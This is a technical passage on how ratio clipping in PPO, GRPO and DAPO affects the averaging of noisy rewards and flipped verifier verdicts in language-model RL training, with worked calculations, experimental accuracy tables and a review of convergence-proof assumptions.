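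The fast rate applies only once the error $\epsilon$ is small compared with $\beta$. For problems with many steps, Liu proves that the number of samples needed grows like $1/(\epsilon\max\{\epsilon,\beta\})$, apart from factors for the size of the problem and the horizon. If the penalty is used only to get close to the highest reward, $\beta$ has to be smaller than $\epsilon$, and the rate returns to $1/\epsilon^2$. A very strong penalty makes the reference policy nearly optimal for the penalized objective, so the learner needs no data.

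Zhao and colleagues' guarantee also requires *coverage*, which means that responses from the reference policy must provide enough information about the reward of every other response. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes this condition by using an optimistic learner, which favours responses whose reward is still uncertain.

RLOO and GRPO don't fit a reward function to past scores. They use each batch for one or a few steps and then discard it, so old scores affect later updates only through the policy's parameters. The theory behind pooling scores also assumes that the family of reward functions contains the true average reward. If it doesn't, the fitted function has an error that more data cannot remove.

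## What ratio clipping does to the averaging

PPO and GRPO can limit an update by clipping the probability ratio instead of penalizing KL divergence from the previous policy. With the penalty, errors cancel because each update changes the log-odds between two responses in proportion to the difference in their observed rewards. With clipping, errors cancel only to the extent that the change in log-odds stays proportional to that difference.

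### Which pushes clipping stops

The effect of clipping depends on the sign of the advantage. Li and colleagues reduce the clipped objective to two cases: response $i$ contributes $A_i\min(\rho_i,1+\delta)$ if its advantage is positive and $A_i\max(\rho_i,1-\delta)$ if it is negative. Wherever these expressions aren't flat, their gradient is $\rho_iA_i\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$, which gives six combinations:

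| Advantage | Ratio below $1-\delta$ | Ratio inside the band | Ratio above $1+\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | push up | push up | no push |
| Negative | no push | push down | push down |

Clipping removes only the gradients that would move a ratio further outside the band, and leaves those that would move it back at full strength. It does not itself pull a ratio back. Suppose a response with a positive advantage has reached a ratio of 1.5, because one gradient step was too large or because updates on similar responses raised its probability too. Its term in the objective has zero gradient there, whereas a proximal KL penalty would pull the response back towards its old probability. Ratios in the next batch are relative to the new policy, so clipping never corrects the excess. Since the band moves with the policy, 13 updates that each reach the upper edge of 1.2 are enough to make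 a response ten times as likely.

On the first gradient step after new responses arrive, the old and new policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. If a trainer takes only one step per batch, clipping never has any effect, and the learning rate alone determines how errors average. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes PPO as a series of cycles, each starting with a plain policy-gradient step and continuing with further steps on the same data. The paper proves that the bias of these later steps grows at most in proportion to how far the parameters have moved since the data were collected.

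The effect of clipping also depends on whether the ratio is computed per token or per response. With $\delta=0.2$ and a separate ratio for each token, as in PPO and the original GRPO, the log-probability of a 1,000-token response can rise by 182 before all its tokens reach the upper edge. With one ratio for the whole response, it reaches the edge after rising by 0.182.

### Every ratio at the edge

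The clipped objective reaches its maximum when every response with a positive advantage has a ratio of at least $1+\delta$ and every response with a negative advantage has a ratio of at most $1-\delta$. Repeatedly reusing one batch would therefore push all the ratios to these thresholds, if the network could move them independently. The numbers in this subsection are calculations for that limiting case, with whole-response ratios that stop exactly at the thresholds, and not measurements from training runs.

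With $\delta=0.2$, a positive advantage of any size raises the log-probability by $\log1.2\approx0.182$, and a negative one lowers it by $|\log0.8|\approx0.223$. If a response gets positive and negative advantages equally often, its log-probability drifts down by an average of $0.020$ per update. After 100 such updates, the drift alone reduces its probability to about 13 percent of the original value.

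DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses a lower clipping width of 0.2 and an upper width of 0.28. The upward move is $\log1.28\approx0.247$ and the average drift is $+0.012$, which multiplies the probability by 3.3 over 100 updates. An upper width of 0.25 would remove the drift, because $1.25\times0.8=1$.

The drift is the same for all responses whose signs are evenly mixed. It shifts probability between responses that the policy samples often and those it samples rarely. Shao and colleagues conjecture, according to Mao and colleagues, that clipping favours behaviour that is already likely under the model.

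Groups with uneven numbers of correct and incorrect responses produce larger shifts. The advantages in a group add up to zero, but the changes in log-probability that take each response to the edge of the clipping range do not. If one response out of eight is correct, these changes add up to $0.182-7\times0.223\approx-1.38$. If seven are correct, they add up to $+1.05$. In the limiting case, the sampled responses therefore become less likely overall on hard prompts and more likely on easy ones.

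With binary verdicts, comparisons between two responses in the same group remain sound under clipping. Their relative log-odds change only if the checker accepts exactly one of them, and then by $0.182+0.223=0.405$ in favour of the accepted one. If the checker accepts them independently with probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the average change is $0.405\,(\alpha-\beta)$ in favour of the first. For a correct and a wrong response with randomly flipped verdicts, $\alpha-\beta$ is Youden's index $J$. Fresh flips therefore slow learning by the same factor as they do without clipping, and their effects on this comparison still average out.

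### A better response that loses

Graded rewards lack this protection. For example, if response A gets a reward of 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, while response B always gets 1, then A is better, with an average reward of 2. In a group with one of each, the group-mean advantages are $+4.5$ for A and $-4.5$ for B when A gets 10, and $-0.5$ and $+0.5$ when A gets 0. The average advantage of A is $0.2\times4.5-0.8\times0.5=+0.5$, so an update in proportion to the advantages shifts probability towards A on average.

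At the edges of the clipping band, the update depends only on the sign of each comparison. A's log-odds rise by 0.405 in a fifth of the groups and fall by 0.405 in the rest, an average loss of 0.243. Raising A's prize from 10 to 1,000 would not change that average.

The smoother limit in the Kimi-style update behaves differently. The solution that Xu and colleagues derive for it is equivalent to

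$$\log\rho+\frac{\nu}{\lambda^2}\,\rho=\frac{r-\bar r}{\lambda}$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of new to old probability. For a small ratio the logarithm dominates, so downward moves stay close to those of an exact KL step. For a large ratio the other term dominates, and the ratio itself, instead of its logarithm, grows in proportion to the advantage. Large upward moves are therefore smaller than with a KL penalty alone, but they still increase with the reward.

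The table gives the change in the log-odds of A over B in the first update if the two start out equally likely, there are no other responses, and each problem is solved exactly:

| Limit on the update | A pays 10 | A pays 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal KL penalty, $\lambda=10$ | +0.90 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Kimi-style, $\lambda=10$ | +0.83 | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| Proximal KL penalty, $\lambda=1$ | +9.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
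| Kimi-style, $\lambda=1$ | +5.21 | −0.91 | +0.31 |
| Clipping, $\delta=0.2$, at the edges | +0.405 | −0.405 | −0.243 |

With the KL penalty, A has the higher total after 100 such groups with probability about 0.99. The Kimi-style update also favours A on average here, though by a much smaller margin when $\lambda$ is small. Clipping at the edges favours B, and more groups make this result more certain. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect in groups of two. Removing that division, as Dr. GRPO does, doesn't help if clipping then discards the sizes.

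### A few steps per batch

Training with a few gradient steps per batch lies between the first step, where clipping has no effect, and the limiting case. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) derives the result of several mirror-descent steps on a clipped objective. Apart from normalization, each response's log-probability changes by $C\,A$, where $A$ is the response's advantage and $C$ is the step size times the number of steps before its probability ratio leaves the clipping range.

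With ten steps of size 0.1 and $\delta=0.2$, an advantage of 0.1 raises the log-probability by 0.01 per step and never reaches the clipping edge, so the total change is 0.10. An advantage of 1 raises it by 0.1 per step and passes the edge on the second step, so the total change is 0.20. An advantage ten times as large therefore moves the log-probability only twice as far.

The weight $C$ depends on the advantage, including its error, so errors that average to zero before the update may not average to zero after it. Suppose the checker accepts a response 20 percent of the time and the baseline is exactly 0.2. The advantage is $+0.8$ for an accepted response and $-0.2$ for a rejected one, which averages to zero. With the same ten steps, the ratio for an accepted response passes the edge after three steps and the update adds 0.24, while a rejected response takes all ten steps and the update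 subtracts 0.20. The average change per update is $0.2\times0.24-0.8\times0.20=-0.112$, whereas without clipping it would be zero.

### Protection against extreme errors

Clipping's insensitivity to A's rare payoff can also be an advantage. Suppose the 10 is a scoring error and A is really worth 0, so B is the better response. The error raises A's average reward to 2, so an update that averages rewards converges on A, while clipping at the edges selects B. This is like choosing between a mean and a median, because A has the higher mean reward and B has the higher median. Which is more reliable depends on whether rare, very high scores are more often real or mistaken.

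The benefit of clipping is clearer when the scorer makes a single large error. Suppose scores normally lie between 0 and 1, but the scorer once returns 100. With $\lambda=10$, an exact KL step raises the response's log-odds against the others by about 10, a factor of 22,000. If another response is truly better by 0.5 points, it takes about 200 updates to cancel that gain. If the update instead stops at the edge of the clipping range, the error adds 0.182 to the response's log-probability, and a single update with a negative advantage more than reverses it.

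An answer checker that returns only 0 or 1 can't make such extreme errors, but normalization can still produce large advantages. In the earlier group of eight correct responses with one false failure, the failed response got an advantage of $-2.65$ and the others got $+0.378$ each. If the gradient steps on a batch have a total size of 0.2, the failed response would lose 0.53 in log-probability without clipping and about 0.22 with it. The other seven stay inside the band and gain 0.076 each. Clipping more than halves the failed response's decrease, but the eight changes then add up to $+0.31$ instead of zero, so false failures raise the combined log-probability of the sampled responses.

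Huang and colleagues defend clipping on different grounds. The clipped objective has the same gradient, up to sign, as a weighted classification loss. The sign of the advantage is the label for whether the ratio should go up or down, and its size is the example's weight. They argue that a good value network gets the sign wrong mainly when the advantage is close to zero, so most wrong labels have little weight.

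This argument does not apply to noisy verdicts in critic-free training. When a checker wrongly fails one response in a group of eight correct ones, that response's group-mean advantage is $-0.875$, which is far from zero. If the policy then reaches the edges of the clipping band, the weights no longer have any effect.

### Clipping in runs with flipped verdicts

El Mansouri and colleagues tested whether clipping can replace their correction for flip rates. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K for 50 steps using Dr. GRPO with artificially flipped verdicts, and compared four clipping settings. The PPO setting clipped the ratio at 0.2 below and above 1, the DAPO setting at 0.2 below and 0.28 above, and the tight setting at 0.1 below and 0.15 above. The fourth setting had no effective limit.

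| $\rho^+$, $\rho^-$ | Clipping | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | None | 51.3% | 58.0% |
| | DAPO | 57.4% | 59.6% |
| | PPO | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| | Tight | 50.3% | 51.4% |
| 0.2, 0.3 | None | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| | DAPO | 52.8% | 57.8% |
| | PPO | 53.8% | 58.8% |
| | Tight | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| 0.3, 0.4 | None | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| | DAPO | 47.8% | 54.8% |
| | PPO | 48.5% | 56.2% |
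| | Tight | 34.4% | 33.1% |

Without the correction, PPO clipping raised accuracy by a similar amount at every noise level, between 5.7 and 6.8 points. From the lowest flip rates to the highest, accuracy fell by 9.5 points without clipping and by 8.4 with PPO clipping. This suggests that clipping made training steadier in general and did little about the noise itself, but there is no run with clean rewards to confirm it. After 50 steps, the uncorrected runs with PPO clipping were within 3 points of the final accuracy of the longer runs without clipping.

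El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that clipping stabilizes the updates but doesn't remove the bias from false verdicts. The calculation for binary verdicts is consistent with this, since the factor $J$ stays the same in the limiting case. The correction still added 2.2 to 7.7 points with DAPO and PPO clipping. But in Dr. GRPO the correction amounts to dividing the advantages by $J$, so some of that gain could come from larger updates.

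Tight clipping gave the lowest accuracy in every comparison and removed almost all the benefit of the correction. It permits only small changes to the policy, and noisier verdicts require more updates, so 50 steps may have been too few. If so, longer runs would narrow the gap.

The DAPO and PPO settings differed by at most 1 point without the correction, and neither was consistently better, so these runs give no reason to prefer asymmetric clipping under noise. In theory, asymmetric clipping should not have a large effect on the choice between two sampled responses either, because at the clipping limits, the wider upper limit raises the change in log-odds from 0.405 to 0.470 without changing its direction. The comparison is weak evidence, however, because the four settings also differed in a third limit, which appears to restrict updates from responses with negative advantages and high ratios,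 and because chance could account for differences of a point or two.

### What the convergence proofs assume about errors

Several papers prove that training with a clipped objective converges, but convergence doesn't require errors to cancel. Huang and colleagues give two proofs. The first covers a policy with a separate probability for each action. It assumes that every action appears infinitely often in the data and that the true advantages are known, so there are no advantage errors to average.

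Their second proof covers neural networks. It bounds the smallest loss over $T$ updates by an expression that contains

$$\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon'_t)}{T\,L_C\,(1-\gamma)}$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ and $\varepsilon'_t$ measure the sizes of the approximation errors at update $t$, and $L_C$ is a lower bound on the weight $C$. None of these terms is negative, so errors of opposite sign can't cancel as they do in the theorem of Vieillard and colleagues. The guarantee improves only if each error gets smaller, for example with wider networks or more training of the value function.

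The same proof implies that the width of the band changes the speed of convergence only by a constant factor. Huang and colleagues had expected the width to act like the coefficient of a KL penalty, which affects the rate. In their analysis, the width determines how many inner steps take effect, and the step size determines how large they are.

Döring and colleagues come closer to real implementations, because their proof covers several passes over the same data in shuffled minibatches. They bound the squared size of the policy gradient, which is zero when no small change in the parameters would improve the policy. Most terms of the bound shrink with more cycles and suitably small steps. Two do not:

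$$\frac{12\sigma^2}{N}+12\,T^2\,\Pi_*^2\,b^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples per batch, $\sigma^2$ their gradient variance, $T$ the number of time steps in an episode (1 if the whole response is a single action), $\Pi_*$ a limit on the size of $\nabla\log\pi$, and $b$ the largest bias in the advantage estimates. A persistent error that differs between responses enters through $b$, and one would expect it to remain. The first term comes from fresh noise, which larger batches reduce but more cycles do not, so the bound includes averaging within a batch but not between batches. Averaging between batches may still happen, and Döring and colleagues expect that the analysis can be improved.

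Their clipping also differs from the usual kind because it drops the gradient of any response whose ratio is outside the band, whatever the sign of its advantage, even when that gradient would move the ratio back inside. They leave asymmetric clipping, KL penalties and critic-free methods such as GRPO to future work.

More recent proofs make similar assumptions. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) assumes that the advantages are bounded and that the noise in each update has bounded variance given everything that came before. It omits advantage normalization, which would require a separate bias term. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies clipping to control problems, proves convergence for exact expectations, with no sampling error. Its proof relies on the clipped and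 unclipped objectives agreeing to first order at the starting policy. Because of this agreement, clipping also leaves the averaging intact as long as each batch changes the policy only a little.
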